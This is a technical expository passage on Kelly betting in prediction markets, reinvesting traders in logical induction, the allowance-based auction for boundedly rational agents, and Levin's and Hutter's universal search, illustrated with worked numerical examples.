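Cover and Ordentlich found that their guarantee is hardest to improve on in a betting market, where one asset pays out and the others become worthless. In such a market, a constant rebalanced portfolio follows a rule that John Kelly published in 1956.

Suppose a bettor has $100 and thinks a sentence has a 60 per cent chance of being true, while its price is 50 cents. Betting all $100 has the highest expected profit, but a bettor who keeps doing this will almost certainly go broke. Betting a small fixed amount is safer, but the winnings don't compound. Kelly's rule chooses the stake that gives wealth the highest expected rate of compound growth. If the bettor's probability q is above the price p, the stake is a fraction

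(q − p)/(1 − p)

of the bettor's wealth. Here it is 20 per cent, so the bettor buys 40 shares for $20 and ends the day with $120 or $80. If q is below p, the bettor stakes (p − q)/p of their wealth on the sentence's negation.

Putting 60 per cent of the money into the sentence and 40 per cent into its negation has the same result. The $60 buys 120 shares and the $40 buys 80, so the bettor again ends with $120 or $80. A Kelly bettor whose probability never changes therefore holds a constant rebalanced portfolio of the two kinds of share.

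Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, study a market in which everyone bets this way. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their own use of market prices bears "heavy resemblance" to this work. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove two results about such a market:

- The price at which purchases and sales balance is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth.
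- If the sentence is true, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by q/p. If it is false, it is multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − p). These are the same changes that Bayes' rule makes to the weights of predictors.

The earlier predictors A and B can serve as bettors. A starts with $25 and always gives a probability of 90 per cent, and B starts with $75 and always gives 50 per cent. The price is 60 cents. A spends 75 per cent of its money, $18.75, on 31.25 shares. B spends a sixth of its money, $12.50, on 31.25 shares of the negation. If the sentence is true, A ends with $37.50 and B with $62.50. Bayes' rule likewise raised A's weight from 25 to 37.5 per cent after the first correct bit.

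The market's log loss exceeds any bettor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the bettor's share of the starting money. This is the Bayesian bound, and here it holds because nobody can end up with more than all the money. A bettor's share doubles for each bit by which its log loss is lower than the market's. A bettor who starts with one millionth of the money can multiply its share by at most a million, which is about 20 doublings, so its log loss can be at most about 20 bits lower than the market's.

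Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors with equal starting wealth and randomly chosen fixed probabilities, betting on an event with a 50 per cent chance. The price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened so far. In one run, after the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the richest bettors were those with probabilities near two thirds. Because each bettor's probability was fixed, every change in the price came from money moving between bettors.

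### Why fractional stakes need no cap

A Kelly bettor whose probability lies strictly between 0 and 1 can't go broke, because each bet multiplies its wealth by q/p or (1 − q)/(1 − p), and both are positive. If the bettor with $100 stakes 20 per cent of its current wealth each time and loses ten bets in a row, it has $10.74 left. Each stake is only a fraction of the remaining money, so the total loss never reaches $100. All the bettors together can't lose more than their combined starting wealth, even if there are infinitely many.

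Budgeter imposes a similar limit from outside, but a trader that overspends never trades again, whereas a Kelly bettor can keep betting and recover.

Some bettors are still more cautious and stake only a fixed fraction of the Kelly bet. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as using the full rule with an average of one's own probability and the market price. A bettor can also adjust the weights in this average by treating the two as experts. If each starts with half the weight, the bettor can never lose more than half its wealth, because it never bets the half assigned to the market price.

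A logical inductor still needs Budgeter, because its list includes traders that double their stakes after every loss. But Budgeter never changes the orders of a trader that starts with an imaginary $1 and always stakes only part of what it has left. Its net loss never reaches $1, so even its copy with a $1 budget makes all of its trades.

### Reinvesting in a logical inductor

The list of efficient traders includes many that record their wealth in a named intermediate result and order shares in proportion to it. Such a trader's weight in the combined trader never changes, but its orders grow with its wealth.

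Suppose a market prices a new true sentence at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence the next day. One trader buys 0.2 shares a day, which cost 10 cents and earn 10 cents. Another starts with an imaginary $1 and buys 0.02 shares for every dollar it has, so it stakes 1 per cent of its wealth and grows by 1 per cent a day. If either trader is at position 20, its copy with a budget of $1 can gain at most 3 × 2²¹ dollars, or about $6.3 million:

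| | Gain on the first day | Gain after 1,000 days | Days to reach $6.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat stake | 10 cents | $100 | about 63 million |
| Reinvesting | 1 cent | about $21,000 | about 1,570 |

The reinvesting trader is behind for the first year, but it reaches the limit in a little over four years, while the flat-stake trader takes about 172,000 years. Raising the flat stake doesn't help much, since even a trader that stakes 99 cents a day takes more than 16,000 years.

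No trader can pass the limit, so the market can't keep offering these prices for longer than a trader takes to reach it. The reinvesting trader reaches it faster, so it gives a much better guarantee about how soon the prices must improve.

The pattern doesn't have to be perfect. If only 55 per cent of the sentences are true and the price is 50 cents, Kelly's rule is to stake 10 per cent of wealth. Wealth then grows by about 0.5 per cent a day in the long run and reaches the limit in about 3,100 days on average.

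Reinvesting also speeds up the earlier example, in which a good trader was held back by a bad one with 512 times its weight. When both traders placed orders that depended only on the price, the price took about 5,200 days to reach 70 cents. If the good trader instead follows Kelly's rule with a probability of 90 per cent and an imaginary starting wealth of $1, its wealth grows by almost 80 per cent a day while the price is near 50 cents. The price passes 70 cents on day 11, even though the bad trader trades as before and has lost less than $1 by then.

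Garrabrant and colleagues mostly use traders with limited stakes in their proofs. For example, the trader used to prove that a logical inductor gives the right probabilities to sentences with no visible pattern never has more than one share in unsettled bets. Such traders are enough to prove that a mistake can't last forever, because the proof only requires that their gains have no upper limit. Limited stakes make those gains slow, but the market may correct the mistake faster than these traders profit from it.

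### Getting the money back in time

A trader's wealth can compound only if each bet pays out before the trader uses the money again. In the market that Beygelzimer and colleagues study, bets pay out at the end of every round, but in a logical inductor the timing depends on the deductive process.

Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that doubles its money on every bet but goes deeper and deeper into debt. It spends $1 a day, and the bet it makes on day n pays out $2 on day 4n. By day 1,000 it has spent $1,000 and received only $500. A trader that counted its expected winnings as wealth would fail in the same way, but faster. To be safe, a trader can count only money it has in every plausible world.

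A fixed delay does limited harm if the trader can keep many bets open at once. When every bet takes 30 days to settle, the trader can hold 30 bets, each for 1 per cent of its settled wealth, and it then needs about 2,000 days instead of 1,570. If it waited for each bet to settle before making the next, it would need about 47,000 days, or 129 years.

Growing delays are much worse. If a bet made on day n settles on day 2n and the trader makes one bet at a time, the day number doubles with every bet. By the thousandth bet it has about 300 digits.

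A trader can sometimes recover its money without a proof by selling its shares. If a price keeps swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader that puts 90 per cent of its wealth into the sentence at each low and sells at each high increases its wealth by 45 per cent with each swing. It would reach the $6.3 million limit after 43 swings, whereas a trader that buys one share each time would need about 31 million.

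The trader may also recognize a win long after the proof appears, because it has limited time for checking its bets.

### The reinvesting trader's own place in the list

A reinvesting trader is a different program from the flat-stake trader that uses the same pattern, so it has its own position in the list. It needs extra code to track its wealth and settled bets, so it will probably come later in a list that starts with the shortest programs.

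The limit on gains doubles with each later position, so a trader whose wealth grows by 1 per cent a day needs about 70 more days to reach it. Its delay therefore depends on the logarithm of its weight, as in a Bayesian mixture. For a flat-stake trader, the time needed doubles with each later position.

At position 1,000 instead of 20, the reinvesting trader takes about 70,000 days (191 years) to reach its limit, still far less than the 63 million days the flat-stake trader needs at position 20. Even if we count the days it must wait before it can start, the reinvesting trader loses its advantage only after about position 890,000.

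## Paying traders a regular allowance instead of a fixed budget

A Kelly bettor can recover from losses because it always holds some money back. Budgeter permanently bans a trader that overspends its budget, so only the trader's copies with larger budgets keep trading. Another arrangement pays every trader a small allowance each round, so none stays broke forever. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses this arrangement for an agent that makes choices rather than setting prices.

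### Recommendations and promises

In each round, the agent picks one option from a finite list, states an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1, which we can read as dollars. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward.

Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

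- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent has tested it by following its recommendation, and the rewards in those tests have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose one option always pays 60 cents, and a hypothesis recommends it and promises 60 cents. The option always pays what the hypothesis promises, so the agent's estimate must be at least 60 cents from some round on. Because the agent can't overestimate on average, it must also earn at least 60 cents a round in the long run.

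The same reasoning applies to mathematical uncertainty. Suppose a bet pays $1 if some distant binary digit of π is 1, and no feasible calculation can predict such digits. A hypothesis that recommends this bet and promises 49 cents does better than its promise on average, so the agent can't keep estimating the bet's value at less than 49 cents.

Both conditions use only rewards that the agent actually receives. Hedge also uses the losses of experts it did not follow, and Oesterheld and colleagues describe a choice where using those losses causes a problem. One option pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the agent's own program picks the first option and nothing otherwise. Whichever option the agent picks, the other would have paid 50 cents more. If one expert always recommends the first option and another always recommends the second, the agent's average regret against at least one of them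 is 25 cents or more. Unpredictable random choices would avoid this, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on randomness. An agent that meets both conditions learns to take the 50 cents.

### The auction

Each hypothesis has its own wealth, which can start at zero. A round has four steps:

1. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less.
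2. The highest bidder wins. The agent follows its recommendation and adopts the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis, including the winner, receives an allowance.

Each hypothesis's allowances must add up without limit over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses, averaged over the rounds so far, must shrink towards zero. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest paying hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. The first hypothesis gets $1, 50 cents, 33 cents and so on, which add up without limit. All the hypotheses together get about $1.64 in round 1 but only 0.16 cents in round 1,000.

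For a worked case, take two hypotheses and start at round 25, when the allowances are about 4 cents for the first hypothesis and 1 cent for the second. In every round the agent can take a certain 60 cents or a gamble. Hypothesis A, at position 1, recommends the gamble and promises 90 cents. Hypothesis B, at position 2, recommends the certain 60 cents and promises exactly that. Suppose A has $1.20 and B has $1.00:

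| Round | A's wealth | A's bid | B's wealth | B's bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $1.20 | $0.90 | $1.00 | $0.60 | A | $0.40 |
| 26 | $0.74 | $0.74 | $1.01 | $0.60 | A | $0.20 |
| 27 | $0.24 | $0.24 | $1.02 | $0.60 | B | $0.60 |

After round 25, A has 120 − 90 + 40 + 4 = 74 cents. It still promises 90 cents in round 26 but can bid only 74, which is enough to win. It loses most of that too, and B outbids it in round 27. After the three rounds, A has 28 cents and B has $1.03.

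### Why both requirements on the allowance matter

The agent's estimates in these rounds add up to $2.24 and its rewards to $1.20, so it overestimated by $1.04. The hypotheses paid that amount, using 15 cents from allowances and 89 cents from their combined wealth. Their wealth can't fall below zero, so if they all start with nothing, the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance paid so far. The average allowance shrinks towards zero, so the agent meets the first condition.

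Because the total allowance is unlimited, the agent also meets the second requirement by testing every hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's estimate infinitely often. If such a hypothesis never won again, its allowances would eventually bring its wealth above $1, and from then on it could bid everything it promised. It would then win the next time its promise was the highest, which contradicts the assumption that it never won again.

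Whenever its promise exceeds the agent's estimate, its wealth must be less than its promise, and so less than $1. It must therefore have lost all but $1 of the allowances it has ever received. Those allowances grow without limit, so its losses do too. (A capped bid is lower than the promise, so the rewards fall short of the promises by at least as much as the hypothesis loses.)

### Coming back from a bad start

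After round 27, if B is its only rival, hypothesis A next wins in round 39, once its allowances have brought its balance above 60 cents. If the gamble pays 95 cents every time from then on, A earns more than it bids, soon has enough to bid its full 90 cents, and keeps winning every round. Its earlier losses have delayed it by 11 rounds.

If the gamble keeps paying 20 cents, A loses most of its money again and has to save up. Its next wins come in rounds 58, 87 and 130, with each wait about one and a half times as long as the last. A wins about 26 times between round 28 and round one million, and each win costs the agent 40 cents compared with the safe option. The allowance keeps funding a bad hypothesis forever, but here that costs the agent only about $10 in a million rounds.

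Hypotheses further down the list wait much longer. A hypothesis at position 10 gets a hundredth of A's allowance, which comes to 14 cents over a million rounds. More generous allowances would help. For instance, 1/(√n × i²) dollars also meets both requirements:

| | 1/(n × i²) | 1/(√n × i²) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds until position 10 has received 60 cents | about 6 × 10²⁵ | about 940 |
| Paid to all hypotheses in a million rounds | about $24 | about $3,300 |
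| Limit on the average overestimate after a million rounds | 0.002 cents | 0.33 cents |

The second schedule seems far better for most purposes, since a third of a cent per round is a small price for giving the tenth hypothesis any influence. The proofs give no reason to prefer either schedule, because they only concern what happens in the limit.

A hypothesis can join late and receive no allowance until then with little harm, because its allowances after any given round still add up without limit. The agent can therefore start with a few hypotheses and add the rest one at a time.

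### What the existence theorem says about running time

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this auction works for any list of hypotheses that a program can generate, whatever the options and rewards are. Suppose every hypothesis needs at most some constant multiple of g(t) steps in round t, where g grows at least as fast as a logarithm. Then an algorithm can run the agent in at most a constant multiple of g(t) × q(t) steps. The factor q(t) must grow without limit, but it can grow as slowly as one likes, provided that q can be computed within the time allowed for a hypothesis.

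The extra factor comes from running several hypotheses at once, and it must cover both the number that have joined and the largest constant multiple that any of them needs. The rest takes little computation, because the agent picks a winner by comparing a finite list of bids. Unlike a logical inductor, it doesn't have to search for balancing prices or check plausible worlds.

If the hypotheses take t² steps, for example, q(t) could be log₂(log₂ t), which is only about 5 in round one billion. But hypotheses then join extremely slowly. If the number that had joined by round t were q(t) rounded down, the tenth would not join until round 2¹⁰²⁴.

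The agent needs more time than the hypotheses it considers. A second theorem shows that if the list contains every hypothesis computable within a constant multiple of g(t) steps, no agent that meets both conditions can itself run within such a limit. The theorem assumes that in infinitely many rounds the agent has at least two options and estimates less than $1. If the agent were that fast, a hypothesis could run the agent's program, recommend a different option from the one the agent picks, and promise $1. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would reject the hypothesis infinitely often without ever testing it. Similar arguments showed earlier that a predictor can't cover every rival with the same time limit.

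### Decisions with later consequences

The theory covers only decisions whose rewards arrive immediately, and extending the auction to longer plans is difficult. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* considers letting a bidder buy a whole sequence of actions for a single payment, so that nobody can outbid it halfway through the plan. If owners never have to sell, a bidder that starts rich can buy up distant rounds and use the steady income to keep everyone else out.

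Forcing owners to accept a higher offer causes a different problem. Suppose an action leads to a coin toss that pays 15 units on heads and 5 on tails, so it is worth 10 on average. After the toss, a second bidder offers slightly more than 10 on heads and makes no offer on tails. The original owner then gets about 10 on heads and 5 on tails, or about 7.5 on average. It will no longer bid more than that, so an action worth only 8 can win the auction.

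### Why a logical inductor can't pay these allowances

An allowance whose total grows without limit would break the logical induction criterion. Suppose the deductive process has released "1+1=2". Every day, a bad trader with weight 1/4 tries to sell one share of it, and a good trader with weight 1/8 buys one. Instead of a fixed budget, the bad trader receives 1/n dollars on day n, and a multiplier like Budgeter's shrinks its order to what it can afford to lose.

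On each day n from day 2 on, the two orders balance when the price is 2/n dollars below $1. Selling a full share at that price would lose 2/n dollars, so the bad trader can afford to sell only half a share. After weighting, that is an eighth of a share, which matches the good trader's order. The price approaches $1, as it should, but the good trader still gains 2/n dollars a day without taking any risk. These gains add up to about $28 after a million days and grow without limit, so the good trader exploits the market. If the bad trader had a fixed budget of $1 instead, it could afford to sell a full share at any price, and its larger weight would push the price to zero on the first day. It would lose its whole dollar on that share and drop out, so the good trader's gains would stop at $1.

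The auction can tolerate losses of this kind because its first condition limits only the average overestimate. The logical induction criterion instead limits each trader's total gains, so the weighted losses of all the other traders must also add up to a finite amount.

Giving each trader money only once meets this requirement. In *Market Logic I*, which sketches a related market without assuming any particular logic, the nth trader appears on day n with 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ dollars, and the market holds at most $1 in total. Traders can't spend more than they have, so one that loses everything can't recover. Trader 20 also starts with only about a twenty-thousandth of a cent and has to build its wealth.

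Logical induction doesn't need repeated payments because it includes copies of each trader with larger budgets, which keep trading when other copies go bankrupt. The auction needs only one copy of each hypothesis.

### Subsidies for new traders

A market could also give new traders more money if they would have done well on earlier days. Scientists similarly give a new theory some credit for explaining old observations, though usually less than for predicting new ones.

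The danger is that someone can write a trader after seeing the results. Suppose 20 sentences each cost 50 cents until the deductive process settled them. A trader with all 20 answers written into its program would have made $10 by trading one share of each, but its program may be no help in predicting the next sentence. To guard against this, the subsidy could be larger for traders that someone was more likely to pick in advance, such as those with short programs.

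Solomonoff induction has this protection built in. Writing 20 answers into a program makes it about 20 bits longer, which divides its prior weight by about a million. Getting 20 even-odds predictions right raises its relative weight by about the same factor. These effects cancel, so it makes no difference whether the program's author had already seen the answers.

A strict logical inductor gives no credit for trades that a trader did not make. Such credit is unnecessary because a trader that misses the early days loses only a fixed amount, which doesn't affect whether the market meets the logical induction criterion. A fair score for the missed trades would also be hard to calculate. The newcomer's orders would have changed the old prices, and other traders would have responded, so an exact score would require rerunning the whole market. Scoring the newcomer at the old prices is easier but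 can exaggerate its profits.

The market could still satisfy the criterion with limited subsidies. When trader k starts, the market could multiply its weight of 2⁻ᵏ by anything from 1 to 1.5ᵏ, depending on its score at past prices, and then keep the new weight fixed. The weights would add up to at most 3 instead of 1, so the combined trader's net loss could never exceed $6, instead of $2. If trader 20 had the highest score, its weight would be about 1/315 instead of about one in a million. The rest of the proof would work as before.

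## Sharing computing time over all programs: Levin's universal search

The methods described so far divide money or influence among their candidates. In 1973 Levin divided computing time among all possible programs instead. His *universal search* works on any problem whose answers a program can check quickly. It takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest program for that problem, even if nobody knows which program that is.

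### Problems with checkable answers

Levin considered problems of the form "given x, find a y that passes a certain test", where the test is fast and y is not much longer than x. For example, x could be a large number and y one of its factors, or x a mathematical statement and y a proof of limited length. If the answer is 100 bits long, trying every possible y means testing up to about 10³⁰ candidates.

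*A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* (Trakhtenbrot, 1984) reprints Levin's short note, which is famous for showing that some search problems are universal, meaning that a fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all. The note also states the theorem about optimal search, at the end, but does not describe the algorithm. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin recalls that his supervisor, Andrei Kolmogorov, found the idea of optimality too abstract. Levin published the idea only because he was in trouble with the Soviet authorities and friends advised him to print everything he had while he still could.

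### The search in phases

The search uses a programming language in which no program is the beginning of another. If a program of L bits gets a share 2⁻ᴸ of the time, the shares of all programs then add up to at most 1. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

1. In phase i, run each program of up to i bits in turn. A program of L bits gets 2ⁱ⁻ᴸ steps, which must also cover checking its output.
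2. If an output passes the check, print it and stop.
3. Otherwise, start phase i + 1, which doubles every program's limit and admits programs that are one bit longer.

Suppose there are only three programs, and the task is to find a factor of a given number. Program A has 1 bit and always answers 5, which takes one step. Program B has 2 bits and tries 2, 3, 4 and so on, at one step each. Program C has 3 bits and looks for a square that exceeds the number by another square, which takes 10 steps for the numbers below. The table gives the steps each program may use:

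| Phase | A (1 bit) | B (2 bits) | C (3 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| 7 | 64 | 32 | 16 |

For 91, B reaches 7 on its sixth step, in phase 5. The whole search takes 21 steps, including five failed checks of A's answer. For 8,633, B would need 88 steps to reach the factor 89. C finds the factors first, in phase 7, because 8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4). This search takes 95 steps, compared with 10 for C alone.

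The general bound follows from the same schedule. Suppose a program of L bits finds a correct answer in t steps, including the check. It succeeds in the first phase i for which 2ⁱ is at least 2ᴸ × t, so 2ⁱ is less than twice that amount. Phase i takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and all the phases up to it take less than 2 × 2ⁱ. Therefore

search time < 4 × 2ᴸ × t

The 4 comes from restarting every program in each phase. If the search instead kept all programs in memory and ran them side by side, the bound would be 2ᴸ × t.

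### Why the shares depend on length

Because the limits double, the search doesn't need a single time limit for every program. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) describes a simpler search that tries programs from the shortest upwards and gives each the same limit. That search misses any program that needs longer, but raising the limit wastes more time on short programs that never stop. Levin's schedule trades off length against speed, so a 20-bit program that needs a million steps and a 30-bit program that needs a thousand both get enough time in phase 40.

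The shares could also depend on a program's position in a list, as the traders' weights do. *Universal Search* (2003), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, describes a version that gives half the time to program 1, a quarter to program 2, an eighth to program 3 and so on. The slowdown for program k is about 2ᵏ. In a list that starts with the shortest programs, a 40-bit program might be at position one trillion, so its slowdown could be 2 to the power of a trillion, compared with 2⁴⁰ when shares depend on length.

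Hutter points out that the position-based search is slower than the phased search by at most a constant factor. The phased search is itself a program, so it has some fixed position s in the list, and the position-based search runs it on every 2ˢ-th step. This limits the slowdown to a factor of about 2ˢ, but that is still very large, so Hutter prefers the phased version in practice.

### A constant that is still enormous

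The factor 2ᴸ depends on the program, not on the input. If the best program for factoring numbers has 40 bits, the factor is 2⁴⁰ whether the number has ten digits or ten million. A method whose running time grows faster than the best program's will therefore be slower than the universal search on large enough inputs.

The 40-bit program is only as long as five characters of ordinary text, but 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion, so if the program needs one second, the search may take about 35,000 years. Trevisan (2010) notes in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory* that the search may be extremely slow even when a program of about ten bytes solves the problem quickly. For a ten-byte program that needs one second, the bound is almost three million times the age of the universe.

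### What "optimal up to a constant" means

The guarantee holds for each input separately. In the example, B is the better program for 91 and C is the better one for 8,633, and the search stays within the bound for both. If some program solves every solvable case of a problem in polynomial time, so does the universal search, even if nobody has found that program or proved that it works.

The guarantee doesn't indicate how fast the best program is. As Trakhtenbrot stresses, it also doesn't cover inputs that have no answer. The search runs forever on those inputs. The guarantee is of little use if checking answers is slow, because the search may have to check a huge number of wrong ones.

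Trevisan shows that if a better schedule could make the factor grow only polynomially with the program's length, say as L³ instead of 2ᴸ, then P = NP. This would mean that every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a fast solution, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses formulas with true-or-false variables, where the task is to find values that make the formula true. For every solvable formula, there is a program that already contains a solution and prints it almost at once. This program is not much longer than the formula, so a search with a polynomial slowdown would solve every solvable formula in polynomial time. The problem is universal, meaning that a fast solution to it would give a fast solution to every problem with quickly checkable answers.

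This result concerns how the factor grows, and a particular useful program might still be short. Levin doubts that the constants have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so they may have an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing built in. Such a method would need a very concise language, because every wasted bit in a program doubles the search time. Levin admits that this is only a feeling. He also asks whether every algorithm for a universal search problem can be made ten times faster on some infinite set of inputs, a precise question that remains open.

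### Hutter's factor of 5

Hutter's own algorithm replaces the large factor with a large fixed cost. It also works for problems whose answers are hard to check, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, because it runs only programs that come with a proof that they are correct. It does three things at once:

- It spends 10 per cent of its time listing proofs, looking for any that show that a program always gives the right result within a stated time bound.
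- It spends another 10 per cent calculating what those bounds are for the current input.
- It spends the remaining 80 per cent running the program with the lowest bound found so far, for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on. At each restart it switches to a better program if it has found one.

Suppose it has found a program with a time bound of t steps. The program will finish in a run with a limit of at most 2t steps. That run and all the shorter ones before it take at most 4t steps together, and since they get 80 per cent of the time, the total is 5t. The full bound is

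total time ≤ 5 × t + d × (time to calculate t) + c

The constant d doubles with each extra bit in the program and its time bound, but it matters little if the bound is a simple formula such as 2n³. The constant c doubles with each extra bit in the proof. For a proof of only 100 bits, c is about 10³² steps, not counting a further factor for checking each proof. An algorithm that solves the same problem repeatedly spends these c steps only once, because it can store the proofs it has found.

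Hutter shows how to reduce the factor of 5 to just over 4. Schmidhuber, in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, reports that Hutter later found a way to bring it close to 1. The constant term c is harder to avoid. Trevisan's programs with built-in solutions also have short proofs of correctness, so if c grew only polynomially with the lengths of the program and its proof, it would again follow that P = NP.

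### Reusing earlier solutions

The universal search starts from scratch on every input. Schmidhuber's 2002 method solves a series of tasks and stores each successful program. For each new task, it spends half its time on programs that begin with the latest successful one and half on fresh programs. Both kinds can call, copy or edit the stored solutions.

A program that calls a helpful earlier solution can be much shorter than one that includes all the same instructions. If no earlier solution helps, dividing the time in half at most doubles the search time. An earlier method of Schmidhuber's raised the probability of programs that had worked before, which lowered the probability of all the others and could slow later searches by an unknown amount.

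In an experiment, the method first found a program that writes k 1s followed by k 2s for every k up to 30, which took about 0.3 days on a personal computer. Within a few more days, it found one that solves the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for any number of disks up to 30. The 30-disk puzzle takes more than a billion moves, but a short program can generate them. Schmidhuber estimates that reusing parts of the first solution made the second search about 1,000 times faster, the same gain as shortening the program by ten bits.

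The experiment depended on Schmidhuber choosing an easier task that happened to be useful for the harder one, and giving higher starting probabilities to instructions that were likely to matter. The method does not invent easier tasks, and working through a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than solving the final task directly.

### Learned priors

A search can use any probability distribution over programs in place of 2⁻ᴸ, and the slowdown for a program is roughly 1 divided by its probability. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) applies this to language models, which can learn from earlier solutions which steps are likely to work. Every ten bits of such information make the search about 1,000 times faster. If learning raises a program's probability from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻²⁰, the search that might have taken 35,000 years takes at most about 12 days.

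In general, each bit of information that the training data provide about the solution halves the search time. Achille and Soatto note that this follows almost directly from their definition of search time, so the harder question is how many bits real data can provide. They prove that the number can't exceed the complexity of the process that generates the tasks. If a 15-bit program could describe that process, training could make the search at most about 33,000 times faster, however much data there were. They argue that human writing has no such low limit because it keeps referring to new facts, but this assumes that an empirical pattern in text holds.

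Achille and Soatto also show that even with a good prior, a search needs a schedule for running its attempts. Suppose a language model's attempts may take 2, 4, 8, 16 or more steps, and each length is half as likely as the one before. Every length then adds the same amount to the average, so the average is infinite even though every attempt ends. Running one attempt after another to completion can therefore waste a great deal of computing time. It is better to share time among several attempts, or to cut attempts off and restart them on a suitable schedule.

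Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, proves a limit on what built-in knowledge can do for searches that learn about a program only from a score, such as how many symbols of a target sequence it reproduces. Levin's search is one of these. In one example, a program has 40 unknown settings that encode the digits of a binary number, and every wrong combination scores zero. Such a search must try about 550 billion combinations on average. Someone who reads the first number in the target sequence can work out all 40 settings with a few calculations per setting.

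Silva proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of structure built into a search of this kind removes at most one bit of searching, so the gain that Achille and Soatto describe, a factor of two per bit, would be the most such a search can achieve. This is a worst-case result, and a score that rises as a program gets closer to the target can make the search much easier. Methods that examine the target directly can also be faster, but if there are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, every polynomial-time method fails to find some programs that are both short and fast.

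### Sharing time and sharing money

The combined trader uses the same kind of shrinking weights as Levin's search, but it divides money instead of time:

| | Universal search | Combined trader |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 2⁻ᴸ for a program of L bits | 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ for trader k's copy with budget b |
| What the weight scales | Running time | Size of orders |
| Most a bad candidate can cost | Its share of the time | Its budget times its weight |
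| Effect of a small weight | A search up to about 2ᴸ times as long | Gains of up to 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars |
| End | First answer that passes the check | None |

A trader's weight has no effect on how long it may run. Suppose trader 30 has a limit of n³ steps. On day 1,000 it may use a billion steps, although its copy with a $1 budget has a weight of only about one in two billion. If it got that share of a billion steps, it would not complete one step. In Levin's search, a program that runs out of time can be run again in the next phase, but a trader that runs out of time cannot trade that day. If this happened every day, it would never trade.

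Sharing time also makes budgets unnecessary, because even a program that runs forever can't use more than its share. That share both sets the program's influence and limits the harm it can do. A trader's weight can't do both, so traders also need budgets.

The search can stop once an answer passes the check, because that answer is correct whichever program produced it. A market has no such check for traders, so the combined trader never selects a single best one and must keep running every trader that has started.

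A small weight may slow universal search by the factor 2ᴸ again on every new input. In logical induction, a small weight raises the limit on a trader's gains only once, because that limit applies to all days together.

A trader could run a universal search. On day n, for example, it could spend n² steps looking for proofs of sentences that the deductive process has not yet released, and buy shares in any it proves. But the market can benefit from fast ways of finding proofs without this trader. If an efficient program proves sentences before the deductive process releases them, the list of traders already includes one that runs this program at full speed and buys shares in the sentences it proves.

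## What the list of traders adds to the daily computing cost

In universal search, a long list of programs slows the best one down by a constant factor. In a logical inductor, the cost of the list grows over time, because a new trader joins every day and each one runs at full speed whatever its weight. To set the prices for day n, the algorithm has to do four things:

1. Run the first n traders, each for up to its time limit.
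2. Build copies of every trader with budgets from $1 up to Cₙ dollars, where Cₙ is the calculated limit on any active trader's losses.
3. Find the worlds that are still plausible and value each trader's holdings in them.
4. Search for prices at which the combined order gains almost nothing.

A market that had to withstand only one trader would need only half of this work. MarketMaker can stop any single trader from exploiting the market, even one with unlimited losses, so Budgeter would be unnecessary. The check over plausible worlds would also be unnecessary, because only Budgeter uses them.

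| Work on day n | Full list | One trader |
|---|---|---|
| Running traders | n programs | 1 program |
| Budgeted copies | n × Cₙ | none |
| Plausible worlds | up to 2ᵐ cases for a trader with m basic sentences | none |
| Price search | all sentences that any active trader uses | that trader's sentences |

### Running the traders

The amount of computation needed to run the traders depends heavily on the order of the list. If the trader at position 10 has a limit of n⁵ steps on day n, it can use 100⁵ (10 billion) steps on day 100.

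The diagonal order can take much more computing time. If the step limits on day n are n + 1, n² + 1, n³ + 1 and so on, the 92nd trader is the first program with the limit n¹⁴ + 1. That trader is active by day 100 and may use about 10²⁸ steps that day, which would take more than 300 billion years at a billion steps a second.

A list can reduce the daily computation by introducing large step limits later. Suppose the limits n and n² are available from the start, n³ from position 1,000, n⁴ from position 10,000, n⁵ from position 100,000, and so on. On day 100, all the traders together need at most about a million steps. On day 100,000, they need up to about 2 × 10²⁵ steps, whereas under the diagonal order a single trader can use about 10²²³⁵ steps.

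A trader that needs n⁵ steps now can't start until day 100,000, but this delay is fixed, and the trader doesn't need a tiny weight as well. The proof requires that every trader eventually starts and that the weighted budgets have a finite sum, so the trader could keep the weight for position 10 and start later.

No ordering of the traders keeps the total time needed to run them within a polynomial in n, because for any fixed power of n, the list must eventually include traders that take longer. But the exponent can grow as slowly as one likes, much as Oesterheld and colleagues keep the overhead of their auction small by admitting hypotheses slowly.

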